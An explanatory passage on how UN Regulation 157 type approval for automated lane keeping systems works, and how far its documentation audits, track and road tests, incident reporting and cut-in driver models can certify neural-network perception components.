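# Vehicle type approval under UN Regulation 157 as a model for certifying learned AI components

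## How cars are approved and why learned components are hard to approve

UN Regulation No. 157 is the first international regulation under which an authority can approve a car that drives itself. It covers only automated lane keeping systems (ALKS), which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways while the driver does something else. It uses type approval, a procedure that authorities have long used for lamps, brakes and seat belts. Carmakers now use neural networks to detect the road and, increasingly, to control how the car responds. These networks learn their behaviour from data instead of following written rules, and it is far from clear that type approval, which was designed for parts such as brakes, can certify them.

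### Type approval and self-certification

Under type approval, an authority certifies before sale that a vehicle design meets a regulation, and the maker may then sell every vehicle of that design. The international version is based on a treaty from March 1958, usually called the 1958 Agreement, whose current text the United Nations (2016) published. The maker applies, submits documents describing the design and supplies a sample vehicle. The approval authority, which each country names, grants or refuses the certificate and is responsible for every aspect of it. A technical service, a testing organisation that the authority designates, carries out tests and inspections on the authority's behalf. After approval, the maker certifies that each car it puts on the market is identical to the approved one, and the authority must satisfy itself beforehand that the factory can build cars that match.

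The commercial purpose of the treaty is mutual recognition. A country that applies a given UN regulation must accept the approvals that other such countries grant under it, "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". The British authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, explains in *UNECE Type Approval* (2024) that every other party to a regulation accepts the agency's approvals under it. OICA (2015), the international association of carmakers, considers mutual recognition the cornerstone of the arrangement because it spares its members from repeating the same tests in each export market.

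Mutual recognition also requires other countries to accept the approving authority's judgement. If the Dutch authority accepts a weak argument, the German one cannot demand a second test before the car goes on sale. A country that later finds cars in breach of the technical requirements informs the authority that approved them, and may prohibit their sale and use until the fault is corrected. The approving country must withdraw the certificate if the fault has not been corrected within three months, or six at the most. Relying on one authority's judgement seldom causes trouble for brakes, because two competent laboratories will measure the same stopping distance. It matters more when approval depends on whether an argument is convincing.

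The treaty also requires each UN regulation to set technical requirements, based on performance rather than design where appropriate, and to include the test methods manufacturers use to demonstrate that performance.

The United States uses self-certification instead of type approval. The maker declares that its vehicles comply, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issues no approvals and acts afterwards. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, a description of its compliance office last revised in 2013, the agency buys new cars from dealers and pays independent laboratories to test them. A failed test leads to an investigation, which can end in a recall or, if the maker will not recall the cars, in a public hearing and a formal finding of noncompliance.

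Tesla's Cybercab, a driverless taxi with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, shows the difference between self-certification and type approval. Tesla certified the car itself and put a small number into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day of the process and data behind that certification, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The audit will consider, among other things, how far Tesla relied on treating certain federal standards as inapplicable to such a car. A type-approval authority would have had to settle that before the first sale.

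The American standards also concern equipment more than driving. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) mentions eight rulemakings that NHTSA has begun in the past year, on matters such as brake pedals, windshield wipers, lighting and mirrors. How to assess the driving itself is still an open question in the United States, and NHTSA plans to ask the public for views on it, according to the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda.

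### Regulation 157 and level 3

Governments negotiate UN vehicle regulations in the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. The forum adopted Regulation 157 in June 2020 with 42 votes in favour, none against and one abstention, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Regulation on uniform provisions* (2020) records. The regulation came into force on 22 January 2021. The UN treaty register now lists 57 parties that apply it, including the European Union, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States, Canada and China are not on the list.

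The first version of the regulation limited the system to 60 km/h and required it to keep the car in its lane. *ALKS*, a page by the Dutch approval authority RDW, describes such a system as primarily a traffic jam assistant. In September 2020, before the regulation was in force, Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h and adding provisions for lane changes. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), most European delegations broadly supported the proposal, as did China and South Korea. Switzerland objected that it was already reviewing its traffic rules on the basis of 60 km/h, and Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the change. One participant pointed to the challenges this kind of automation would bring for technical services and approval authorities.

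The supporters prevailed, and the amended text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), took effect on 4 January 2023 with both the higher speed and the lane changes. Future Transport News reported that the forum had already extended the regulation to trucks, buses and coaches in November 2021. The system may still operate only on roads where the law bars pedestrians and cyclists and where a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. In June 2026, the forum adopted rules without these limits, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems.

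The standards body SAE International maintains a scale of driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 0 the human does all the sustained driving. At level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, and at level 2 it controls both, but the driver must watch the road at all times. At level 3 the system drives under stated conditions, and the human has to take over only on request. A level 4 system never needs a human to take over within its stated conditions, and a level 5 system is not limited to particular conditions. Regulation 157 covers level 3 systems. The UN commission that oversees the forum explained, as Macau Business reported, that a person in the driver's seat of a level 3 car is not driving while the system is on.

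At level 2, the driver is expected to watch the road and brake if the system overlooks a stationary truck. At level 3, the driver need not be watching, so Regulation 157 requires the system to perform the driving task in place of the driver and to manage all situations, including its own failures. When the system reaches a limit, it issues a transition demand, a request that the driver take over. If the driver does not respond, the system carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre, usually by stopping the car. The driver can override the system at any time.

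RDW describes the regulation as a first step from assistance systems, for which the driver is ultimately responsible, towards automated systems, for which the manufacturer is responsible. Even after an authority has accepted the remaining risk and approved the vehicle, the manufacturer stays responsible for its safety over the lifetime of the system. Each country's traffic law determines what the person in the driver's seat may do while the system is driving.

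### The operational design domain and the safety case

A maker has to show only that its system can drive within its operational design domain (ODD), the set of stated conditions, such as road type, speed, weather, light and traffic, for which the maker designed it. A maker might declare, for example, that its system works on German motorways by daylight, at up to 60 km/h, with visible lane markings and no snow. Regulation 157 sets the outer limits, and the maker chooses its own conditions within them. A narrow domain makes the authority's task smaller because the maker has fewer situations to account for. However, the domain is defined by conditions that people can name and measure. A neural network may process two scenes very differently even though they look alike to a person, and the declared conditions may not distinguish between them.

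A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Part of one might argue that a car will stop before it reaches a stationary vehicle because its sensors reliably detect such a vehicle at 80 metres and the car can stop within 40 metres from 60 km/h. Regulation 157 requires an argument of this sort in the maker's documentation, and the authority must verify through spot checks and tests that the argument is strong enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a more recent proposal for a global technical regulation that uses the term itself and would require a comprehensive safety case covering the entire driving task.

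The two premises of that fragment differ in how well they can be inferred from tests. Stopping distance depends on tyres, brakes and road surface, and an engineer who has measured it at 60 km/h can predict it at 50 km/h with some confidence. Detection distance in a modern car depends on a neural network, so predicting it in one case from measurements in another is much less reliable.

### What a learned component is

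A learned component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. An automated car can use learned components for perception, prediction and planning. Perception turns raw signals from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects, such as trucks and lane markings. Prediction estimates where those objects will be in the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed. Makers rely on learning most heavily in perception, often use it for prediction, and have traditionally kept more hand-written rules in planning. Some newer cars merge all three into one end-to-end network that maps sensor data to a driving path or to the controls.

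*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains how a learned component is made and why it is hard to certify. A working group of engineers from companies including Airbus, Renault and the French railway operator SNCF wrote the paper, which covers only the simplest case, in which the network learns from labelled examples and finishes learning before it enters service. Each example pairs an input, such as an image, with the correct answer, such as "pedestrian". An algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The goal is to approximate a target function *f*, which would give the right answer for every possible input.

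Three errors separate the finished network from that target. Call the best function that the chosen type of network could represent *h₁*, the best one that the training data allow *h₂*, and the one at which the training procedure actually stops *h₃*. The distance from *f* to *h₁* is the approximation error, from *h₁* to *h₂* the estimation or generalisation error, and from *h₂* to *h₃* the optimisation error. If *d* is a distance in the ordinary mathematical sense, the total error cannot exceed their sum:

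*d*(*f*, *h₃*) ≤ *d*(*f*, *h₁*) + *d*(*h₁*, *h₂*) + *d*(*h₂*, *h₃*)

A larger network can reduce the first term, more and better data the second, and better training the third. But engineers can't calculate the total directly, because *f* is unknown. They know *f* only through the labels in their dataset, and the dataset is only a sample of what the car will meet.

Delseny and colleagues name two basic differences between machine learning and classical software. Learning involves chance, and data determine the behaviour instead of written instructions. The second difference is the more serious problem for an approval authority. Once engineers freeze a network's parameters, it will normally give the same output for the same input, so an assessor can repeat a test. But repeating a test is of limited help if the assessor has no statement of what the output should be.

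### The missing specification

An authority cannot check a pedestrian detector the way it checks a brake. The requirement for a brake includes a number, such as a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, which a test can measure. A similar requirement for the detector would have to state which patterns of pixels are a pedestrian, and nobody can write that rule. A pedestrian may carry an umbrella, sit in a wheelchair, crouch beside a broken-down car or show only a head above a crash barrier, and every change of light alters the pixels again. A complete list of images that show a pedestrian is also impossible, because even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, can take 256 to the power of 10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits.

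More careful design would not close this gap, because engineers turn to machine learning largely for tasks that are hard to program by hand, such as recognising objects in images. If someone could write a complete rule for recognising pedestrians, there would be much less reason to train a network. Delseny and colleagues list "specifiability" among seven main challenges for certification, along with others such as data quality and robustness.

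An assessor of ordinary safety software can trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems, relies on this tracing. In a pedestrian detector, the assessor can trace a requirement only as far as the neural network. The assessor can still measure how often the network errs on a set of labelled images, and the result holds for images that resemble that set.

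A system can fail outside the set even when no part is broken. Newsday (2026) reported that NHTSA was examining nine crashes in which Tesla's self-driving software was slow to alert drivers in fog and other poor conditions because the cameras did not detect hazards on the road. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation.

A regulator could reasonably argue for approving a learned component on its test performance, without examining its internals, but would need evidence that the component also handles cases similar to those tested. The 1958 Agreement favours performance requirements, and Regulation 157 sets one for the car as a whole by forbidding the system to cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Human drivers are also licensed on a short test, although nobody has a specification of their eyesight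 or judgement. However, an examiner who sees a learner driver stop for a pedestrian in a red coat can assume that the learner would stop for one in a blue coat, whereas the same assumption about a network needs separate evidence.

The track and road tests in Regulation 157 leave out most of the conditions a car meets in its life. For those conditions, the manufacturer has to persuade the technical service during the audit of its safety approach. Much of the assurance therefore depends on the audited argument, the limits of the operating domain and monitoring after sale, as well as on the tests. Which of these still give assurance when the component is learned?

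## What Regulation 157 requires of a manufacturer

Suppose a carmaker wants approval for a system that drives at up to 80 km/h on German and Dutch motorways, in daylight and without snow, and that uses a neural network to detect vehicles and people. The carmaker applies to one authority, such as Germany's, under the version of Regulation 157 that the United Nations published in 2023. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the World Forum adopted four supplements to that version between 2023 and 2025, but they concern details such as lane changes and electromagnetic interference.

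The maker files its application in triplicate, and if the car meets the requirements, the authority must grant the approval.

### The general duties

Paragraph 5.1 sets out what the system must do whenever it is on. It must manage all situations, including failures, and be free of unreasonable risks for the people in the car and for other road users. It must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. If another road user creates the danger, the system must avoid the collision where it can do so safely without causing a second one. It must also obey the traffic rules of the country it is driving in and respond to emergency vehicles.

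No finite set of tests could confirm duties this broad, and the regulation sets numerical requirements for only some of them. For example, at speeds up to 60 km/h the system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. Above 60 km/h it need only "implement strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". In situations without a specific rule, the system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. An annex offers models of such a driver for three kinds of traffic conflict.

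The manufacturer must also declare how far ahead the system can detect other road users. For a top speed of 80 km/h, the declared range must be at least 60 metres. A car braking at 5 metres per second squared, the rate assumed in the regulation's figures, needs about 49 metres to stop from that speed, so a 60-metre range leaves the system about half a second to react. The regulation defines the range as the distance at which the system can "reliably recognise a target", but sets no limit on how often the system may miss one. A neural network's detection range also depends on the target, and the same network may detect a car at 150 metres but a person lying on the road only at 30.

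One clause comes close to describing the typical error of a learned component. A single perception malfunction without any failure "should not induce hazardous event". The manufacturer describes its design strategies against such malfunctions and demonstrates their safety to the technical service. If the network misses a truck in one camera frame, the system can rely on the frames before and after, or on radar. It is less clear whether the clause covers a truck that the network misses in every frame because the truck has an unusual shape. The clause also uses "should" where most of the regulation uses "shall".

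### The documentation package

Most of what the authority learns about the network comes from Annex 4, which governs functional and operational safety. The annex divides the maker's documentation into three parts:

- **An information document** describes the system briefly and becomes part of the approval.
- **A formal documentation package** covers the system's functions, layout, operating limits and safety concept. The authority bases its audit on this package and must keep it available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends.
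- **Confidential material** contains the hazard analysis and the supporting data. It stays with the maker, who must open it for inspection during the audit, for example at its engineering offices, and keep it for the same ten years.

This arrangement protects trade secrets, but it means the manufacturer can keep the most important evidence on its own premises. If the Dutch authority later doubts the German approval, it may find the hazard analysis missing from the German file.

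The formal package must list every input and sensed variable, its working range and how it affects the system's behaviour. An engineer can do this for a wheel-speed sensor, but nobody can describe how each of a camera's millions of pixel values affects a neural network's output. The manufacturer can list "camera image" as one variable, which probably satisfies the regulation's wording but gives the auditor little to check.

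The requirements for hardware are more detailed. The maker must specify where it mounts each sensor, what material surrounds it, how that material is finished and any tolerance on the mounting angle that is critical to performance. It must notify the authority of changes, which are subject to further assessment. Annex 4 has no corresponding requirement for the data used to train a network, apart from one sentence on algorithms that continue to learn. The maker must still identify its software design methods and tools, and show how it determined the "realization of the system logic". An auditor could reasonably use that clause to ask how the maker collected and labelled its training images, but the maker could also answer it with a general account of its software process.

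The package also states the limits of the operational design domain (ODD) and the types of situation in which the system will issue a transition demand. In the example, snow lies outside the ODD, so the system may start only when there is no snow and must issue a transition demand if snow begins to fall. The system therefore has to recognise snow. If it uses a neural network to do so, the limits meant to constrain the learned component also depend on a learned component.

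A separate form lists more than fifty countries. For each one, the manufacturer can declare that it has assessed whether the system complies with local traffic rules.

### The safety concept and the hazard analysis

The safety concept describes the measures that keep the system free of unreasonable risk, whether or not a fault occurs. It includes the manufacturer's written statement that the system is free of such risk. The manufacturer also outlines the software architecture and explains its design provisions. The regulation gives three examples of these provisions: operating with only part of the system, switching to a separate backup, and removing the automated driving function.

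The manufacturer must support the concept with a hazard analysis. The authority inspects this analysis first for the whole vehicle and then for the system. At the system level, the manufacturer must work both from possible hazards to the design and from the design to possible hazards. The regulation names three methods and accepts similar ones.

Fault tree analysis (FTA) is a top-down method. Engineers start with an event, such as the car hitting a stationary truck, and list the combinations of causes that could produce it, such as the brakes failing, or the camera and the radar both missing the truck. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they work from the bottom up, listing the ways each part can fail, such as dirt on a camera lens, and tracing the effect of each failure on the car. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines the commands that pass between the parts of a system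 and when each would be unsafe. It can uncover hazards in which nothing has broken. For instance, the planning software might respond correctly to its input by accelerating the car, when the perception software has wrongly reported an empty lane.

Engineers can enter "the network misses a truck" in any of these analyses, but they need test data to find out how often it will miss one and which trucks it will miss. The authority therefore also inspects the manufacturer's validation plans and results. Validation is the testing meant to show that the system is safe enough in use.

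The inspection must confirm that the manufacturer has covered a list of subjects, including failures, foreseeable misuse by the driver, cyberattacks and how the system makes decisions. The subject most relevant to a learned component is situations within the operational design domain where the system creates a risk because it misinterprets its surroundings or fails to interpret them.

### Two comparisons with manual driving

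The regulation sets two acceptance criteria. The manufacturer must have an overall validation target and supporting results to show that putting the system on the road will not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles. It must also show this for each safety-relevant scenario.

The scenario criterion prevents a manufacturer from offsetting more crashes of one kind with fewer of another. For example, a system might halve rear-end collisions but hit pedestrians more often than human drivers do. Few people walk on motorways, so the total risk could still fall, and the system would then meet the overall criterion but fail the scenario criterion. The scenario criterion is useful for neural networks because their errors may cluster in particular conditions that an average hides.

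The strictness of the scenario criterion depends on how finely the manufacturer divides up the scenarios. If "stationary vehicle ahead" is one scenario, the average for all stationary vehicles hides a weakness in handling overturned trucks. Treating overturned trucks as a separate scenario reveals the weakness, but the manufacturer must have thought of them beforehand. The authority inspects how the manufacturer identified and selected its scenarios, but the regulation provides no complete list to compare them with.

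The regulation is also inconsistent about which human driver sets the standard. It defines unreasonable risk by comparison with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle", while both acceptance criteria mention only manually driven vehicles. Ordinary traffic includes drivers who are tired, drunk or looking at a phone, so a system could do better than the average and still be worse than a careful driver. An authority can, and probably should, treat the definition as governing, but the manufacturer still has to estimate how often careful drivers crash. The regulation gives no figure for that rate or for how confident the manufacturer must be in its result.

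### What the authority checks for itself

An authority cannot repeat the manufacturer's entire analysis, so it spot-checks selected hazards to establish whether the argument is "understandable and logical" and whether the manufacturer has implemented it in the system. It also checks that the manufacturer has completed its validation plan and that the plan is robust enough to demonstrate safety, for example by testing a reasonable share of the chosen scenarios.

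The authority must then simulate a fault in at least one unit by applying the signals a failed unit would produce, and observe how the system reacts. It may not check several simultaneous failures this way. The test works well for a failed camera or a broken steering motor, but it reveals much less about a neural network that mistakes a white truck for sky, because nothing in that unit is broken. Testing only single faults also leaves a gap when a maker relies on redundancy. Two networks trained on similar images may both overlook the same truck, and simulating a fault in one cannot expose the shared weakness.

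The authority can also look for such weaknesses through the checks in Annex 4, which must cover a number of scenarios that are critical for detection and decision-making, such as one involving an object that is difficult to detect. The authority chooses the object, so finding a weakness depends largely on whether its staff can guess where a particular network is weak.

Annex 5 requires a minimum set of tests on a closed track, which the technical service performs or witnesses. The car must stay in its lane, stop for a stationary car, motorcycle or pedestrian, follow a vehicle that brakes hard, and cope with another car that cuts in. It must also stop when the vehicle ahead swerves away and reveals an obstacle. Another test checks that the car does not brake sharply for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole cover or a small branch.

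The authority chooses the speeds, distances and other parameters, so the maker cannot tune the system to one known set of values. The authority has to include difficult cases and, where they exist, cases in which a collision is unavoidable. However, the regulation's guidance grades difficulty mainly by how hard the car has to brake. By this measure, a pedestrian dummy that appears late is a difficult case and a person in an unusual posture at a comfortable distance is an easy one, even though a neural network may be more likely to fail in the second case. The standard targets are soft dummies built to an ISO specification, and a maker can include images of them in its training data. The authority may use other test objects that resemble real road users, which reduces this problem.

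**Road tests.** After the car passes the track tests, Annex 6 requires tests on public roads in ordinary traffic. The authority chooses the routes and times, which must include different light conditions and situations close to the limits of the ODD. It must check, among other things, that the system does not start in a city, follows changing speed limits, and responds to vehicles that merge in front of it.

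The system must operate for at least five hours in heavy congestion and, if its domain includes free-flowing traffic, at least ten hours in free-flowing traffic. Sixteen hours of testing are enough in any case once all the mandatory scenarios have occurred. At 80 km/h, the car in the example would cover at most 1,280 kilometres in that time. Such a drive can reveal frequent faults, such as braking for no reason, but serious collisions are far too rare for it to show whether the system causes fewer of them than careful drivers do.

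Road works, tunnels, toll stations and approaching emergency vehicles are only recommended scenarios. If the drive does not include them, the manufacturer may supply documents or results from its own tests instead. Road works vary greatly in appearance and may cover or contradict the lane markings, so they are among the situations where independent evidence about a perception network would be most valuable.

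The authority may accept simulation as evidence for the safety concept, especially for scenarios that are hard to stage on a track or a road. The manufacturer must show what the simulation can represent and that its results agree with physical tests. Simulation cannot replace the tests in Annexes 5 and 6.

### Who may carry out the audit

Because the assessment depends heavily on the auditor's judgement, Annex 4 requires auditors to have the necessary technical and administrative knowledge. In particular, they must be competent to assess against ISO 26262, which covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, and ISO/PAS 21448, the preliminary version of the standard for systems that work as built but are inadequate for the situation. They must also be able to link the assessment to cybersecurity. Auditors should demonstrate this competence through qualifications or equivalent training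 records.

The clause applies to the auditor, and Annex 4 does not oblige the manufacturer to follow either standard, but a manufacturer whose auditor thinks in terms of ISO 26262 has good reason to organise its evidence the same way. The clause does not mention machine learning. An authority could treat machine learning as part of the necessary technical knowledge, but an auditor with no experience of training or testing neural networks could still meet the specific requirements.

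### Safety management after approval

Annex 4 requires the manufacturer to have a safety management system, a set of processes for managing safety from design to the end of the vehicle's life. The manufacturer must show the authority that it has effective processes for setting requirements, testing, tracking and correcting failures, and releasing software, and that its staff follow these processes. Its departments responsible for different kinds of safety must communicate with each other, and it must arrange periodic independent internal audits.

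These duties extend to suppliers, which matters because many carmakers buy their perception software. The carmaker must arrange, for example by contract, for the supplier's own safety management to meet most of the same requirements. The regulation does not pass on the duty in paragraph 3.5.4 to monitor incidents on the road, so a supplier that trained the network may depend on the carmaker to learn of the network's errors.

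Paragraph 3.5.4 requires the manufacturer to have processes for monitoring safety-relevant incidents and collisions that the system causes, dealing with safety gaps that emerge once cars are on the road, and updating the vehicles. The manufacturer must also report critical incidents, such as a collision with another road user, to the type-approval authorities. The English text of this reporting requirement ends with the words "when critical incidents", as if a verb or a time limit were missing. It sets no deadline and does not fully define a critical incident, and the manufacturer is the first to judge whether its system caused a collision.

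Every car also needs a data storage system for automated driving, a recorder meant to show whether the system or the driver was in control. It logs when the system switches on and off, when and why the system issues a transition demand, and when the system starts an emergency manoeuvre, a minimum risk manoeuvre or, in some cases, a lane change. It also logs severe failures and detected collisions. Each entry has a date and a time accurate to one second, and investigators must be able to identify the software version that was running. The data must survive a crash and be protected against tampering.

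The recorder's required entries include no images and no list of detected objects. Suppose the car in the example hits a mattress on the motorway. The recorder would show investigators that the system was driving, whether it had prompted the driver to take over, and whether it had begun emergency braking. If it had not braked, they could not tell from these entries whether the network had failed to detect the mattress or the planning software had treated it as harmless. An engineer who wants to correct the network needs the camera images from the seconds before the collision. Manufacturers can collect such images, subject to privacy law, but Regulation 157 does not require them to.

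### The 2026 proposals

Several of the changes under discussion in 2026 would bring Regulation 157 into line with Regulation 171, which covers level 2 driver assistance and entered into force on 22 September 2024 (Official Journal of the European Union, *UN Regulation No 171*, 2024). According to a German paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Regulation 171 requires the manufacturer to demonstrate its safety management system to the authority every three years and to report annually, until production ends, on how the assistance system operates. Regulation 157 contains neither duty, so it is less strict in this respect, even though it covers cars whose drivers need not watch the road, as level 2 drivers must.

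The proposal on incident reporting came from the carmakers' association OICA. According to GlobalAutoRegs, OICA suggested in January 2026 that approval authorities upload information about remedial action, meaning a maker's corrections to an approved design, to a secure database called DETA. Under the broader version of April 2026, also recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, the maker would report critical incidents to the authority that granted the approval, and that authority would upload the information in English within 14 days. In May the United Kingdom proposed amendments that kept the 14-day limit, and GlobalAutoRegs describes the result as the intended Supplement 6 to the current version of the regulation. In June that supplement was still under consideration, according to the list of amendments to United Nations Regulation No. 157.

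Sharing would be particularly useful for learned components. All cars with the same software contain the same network, so an error in Germany is likely to recur in Japan under similar conditions. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the database already holds about 153,300 approvals from 23 authorities. A new version, planned for the first quarter of 2027, is to include adaptations for Regulation 157. However, the 14-day limit applies only to the authority, and the published summaries give no deadline for the manufacturer's own report.

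Two other proposals have advanced further. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working party that prepares these rules for the World Forum adopted both in September 2026 and submitted them for a vote in March 2027.

Germany and the United Kingdom drafted a supplement to Regulation 157. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the May draft, a manufacturer would have to show at least every three years that its safety management system still complies. The British representative explained in September that the supplement would apply when an authority extends an approval, so a system already on the road would presumably come under the rule only when its manufacturer next needs an extension.

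The other proposal would let foreign authorities comment before approval. Germany had asked that the granting authority give at least 30 days' notice to every country where the maker wants to use the system. In May, OICA and CLEPA, the association of European parts suppliers, opposed compulsory advance notice, according to GlobalAutoRegs, but were willing to share safety documentation and lists of countries. In July they submitted their own text, which includes a 30-day consultation where other authorities could comment on how the granting authority interprets the regulation. Disputes would go through the procedures of the 1958 Agreement. In the example, the Dutch authority could object before the car goes on sale, but the German one would still decide.

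Germany has also asked the working party on what legal basis a manufacturer's duties can continue after production ends, and what happens to safety when a manufacturer goes out of business. None of these proposals solves this problem. Regulation 157 relies on the manufacturer to monitor and update its system for as long as the function remains on the vehicle.

### Product, process and statement

The steps of the procedure differ in what they examine and in who produces the evidence.

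| Step | What it examines | Who produces the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmation that the system is free of unreasonable risk | The maker's own statement | Maker |
| ODD, detection range and compliance with traffic rules | The maker's declarations, with tests of selected points | Maker, then authority or technical service |
| Hazard analysis | Mostly the process, with spot checks of the product | Maker |
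| Validation against the two acceptance criteria | The product | Maker |
| Simulated fault, track tests and road tests | The product | Authority or technical service |
| Safety management system | The process | Maker |
| Incident monitoring | The process before approval, the product afterwards | Maker |

Almost all independent evidence about the product comes from the physical tests, and even on the track, the manufacturer may run them while the technical service only watches. For a perception network, those tests cover a few dozen situations, and approval depends mainly on the manufacturer's validation results and the auditor's opinion of them.

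No authority could test a network on everything it will encounter, so it makes sense to examine closely how the manufacturer collects data, looks for weaknesses and corrects them. But a sound development process does not guarantee a sound network, because nobody has a complete specification to check the network against. Process audits are therefore most informative when the auditor also sees detailed results for the network itself. Under Annex 4, the auditor decides whether to ask for them.

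The documentation package has the main parts of a safety case: a claim that the system is free of unreasonable risk, an argument that connects hazards to design measures, and evidence from analysis and testing. But the regulation does not require the manufacturer to set out the argument as a single structure in which a reader can trace each claim to its supporting evidence and assumptions. Because the hazard analysis is kept at the manufacturer's premises and the authority makes spot checks, it is possible that nobody outside the company ever reviews the argument as a whole.

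A full safety case would also have to address doubts about its claims. If a manufacturer claimed that its network reliably detects a stationary truck at 80 metres, it would need to say how many images of trucks it tested, how it chose them, how often the network failed, and why the result should hold for trucks that were not in the images. It would also have to disclose results that count against the claim and revise the argument when incidents on the road contradict it. Annex 4 permits an authority to assess validation by measuring test coverage and setting minimum thresholds, but prescribes no threshold. A manufacturer must manage safety gaps and update its cars after an incident, but no clause expressly requires it to correct the claim in its original argument that proved wrong.

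## The careful-driver benchmark when another car cuts in

Regulation 157 replaces much of the auditor's judgement with a formula for one common motorway situation. Paragraph 5.2.5.2 sets out when the system must avoid hitting a slower car that moves into the lane just ahead. An assessor can apply the formula by measuring the two cars' speeds and positions from outside, whether a neural network or hand-written rules determine when the car brakes.

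### The cut-in formula

The formula uses the time to collision (TTC), which is the gap between two cars divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car that is 20 metres behind another and 10 metres per second faster has a TTC of 2 seconds. The system must avoid a collision if, at the moment the other car intrudes into its lane,

TTC > *v_rel* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v_rel* is the difference between the two speeds. In the text that the United Nations published, the moment of intrusion comes when the other car's front tyre crosses a line 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The rule applies only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that moment.

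The first term comes from the physics of braking. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared takes *v_rel* / 6 seconds to slow to the other car's speed. The speed difference falls steadily to zero during that time, so the car closes only half the distance it would at the full difference. The 0.35 seconds cover perception and the build-up of braking force in an automated car, according to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

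Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other car at 40 km/h. The difference is 5.56 metres per second, so the threshold is 0.46 + 0.35 = 0.81 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of about 4.5 metres. The formula therefore requires the system to avoid hitting the other car if it enters the lane 5 metres ahead, but not if it enters 4 metres ahead.

| Automated car | Other car | Speed difference | TTC threshold | Gap |
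|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 40 km/h | 5.56 m/s | 0.81 s | 4.5 m |
| 80 km/h | 40 km/h | 11.11 m/s | 1.28 s | 14.2 m |
| 130 km/h | 80 km/h | 13.89 m/s | 1.51 s | 20.9 m |

Doubling the speed difference more than triples the gap because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The thresholds leave no margin, so a car that brakes exactly as the formula assumes will match the other car's speed just as the bumpers are about to touch.

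If the other car cuts in closer than this, the regulation allows for the system failing to prevent a collision, but forbids it to switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy. The formula also does not cover a car that cuts in closely and then brakes hard, because it applies only when the other car holds its speed. The separate rule on braking vehicles excludes a car that has just cut in below the minimum following distance (26.7 metres at 60 km/h), so only the regulation's general duties apply in that case.

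Mattas and colleagues discuss the alternatives to this kind of rule. A regulator could set an overall safety target, such as a maximum accident rate, and leave the proof to the manufacturer. It could also set a target for a fixed list of scenarios, weighted by how often they occur, or prescribe how the car should drive. The first version of Regulation 157 mainly defined situations that the car must handle without a crash. With this approach, engineers have a clear design target and authorities can check whether the car meets it, but they learn little about how many accidents the system will avoid compared with a human driver. The current version therefore also needs the acceptance criteria of Annex 4.

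### Two simulated drivers

Annex 3 extends the idea to three types of scenario that a single formula cannot describe: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, or the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle (a "cut-out"). For each, engineers simulate a competent and careful human driver. If the simulated driver avoids a collision, that collision counts as preventable, and the automated system should avoid it too. Annex 3 provides two such driver models as guidance but has no rule for cases in which only one of them avoids the collision.

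**Performance model 1** is a reaction-time model. It treats a vehicle's sideways movement as normal wandering until the vehicle's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The simulated driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking reaches 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared, within 0.6 seconds. In a cut-in, the driver brakes only if the time to collision (TTC) is below 2 seconds.

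The 1.15-second delay is the same however quickly the other car moves across. A car drifting sideways at 0.5 metres per second is about 0.95 metres from the middle of its original lane when the simulated driver starts to brake, and has barely reached the marking. At 1.5 metres per second, it is 2.1 metres from the middle, so if the lane is 3.5 metres wide, more than half of the car has already crossed the marking.

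Even this simple model can be interpreted in different ways. Mattas and colleagues, for example, simulated the perception step as a fixed sideways distance of 0.72 metres, whereas in the 2023 text the distance is the sideways speed multiplied by 0.4 seconds. The two distances are equal only at a sideways speed of 1.8 metres per second.

**Performance model 2** is the Joint Research Centre's fuzzy safety model, which brakes earlier and in proportion to the risk. "Fuzzy" means that it grades danger on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of sorting situations into safe and unsafe. It first compares the time the other car needs to close the sideways gap with the time the automated car needs to pass it completely. If the other car would arrive before the automated car is past, with a margin of 0.1 seconds, the model calculates two metrics from the distance between them:

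- **The proactive metric (PFS)** rises as the gap becomes too short for the automated car to stop safely if the other car brakes hard.
- **The critical metric (CFS)** rises as the gap becomes too short even if the other car holds its speed.

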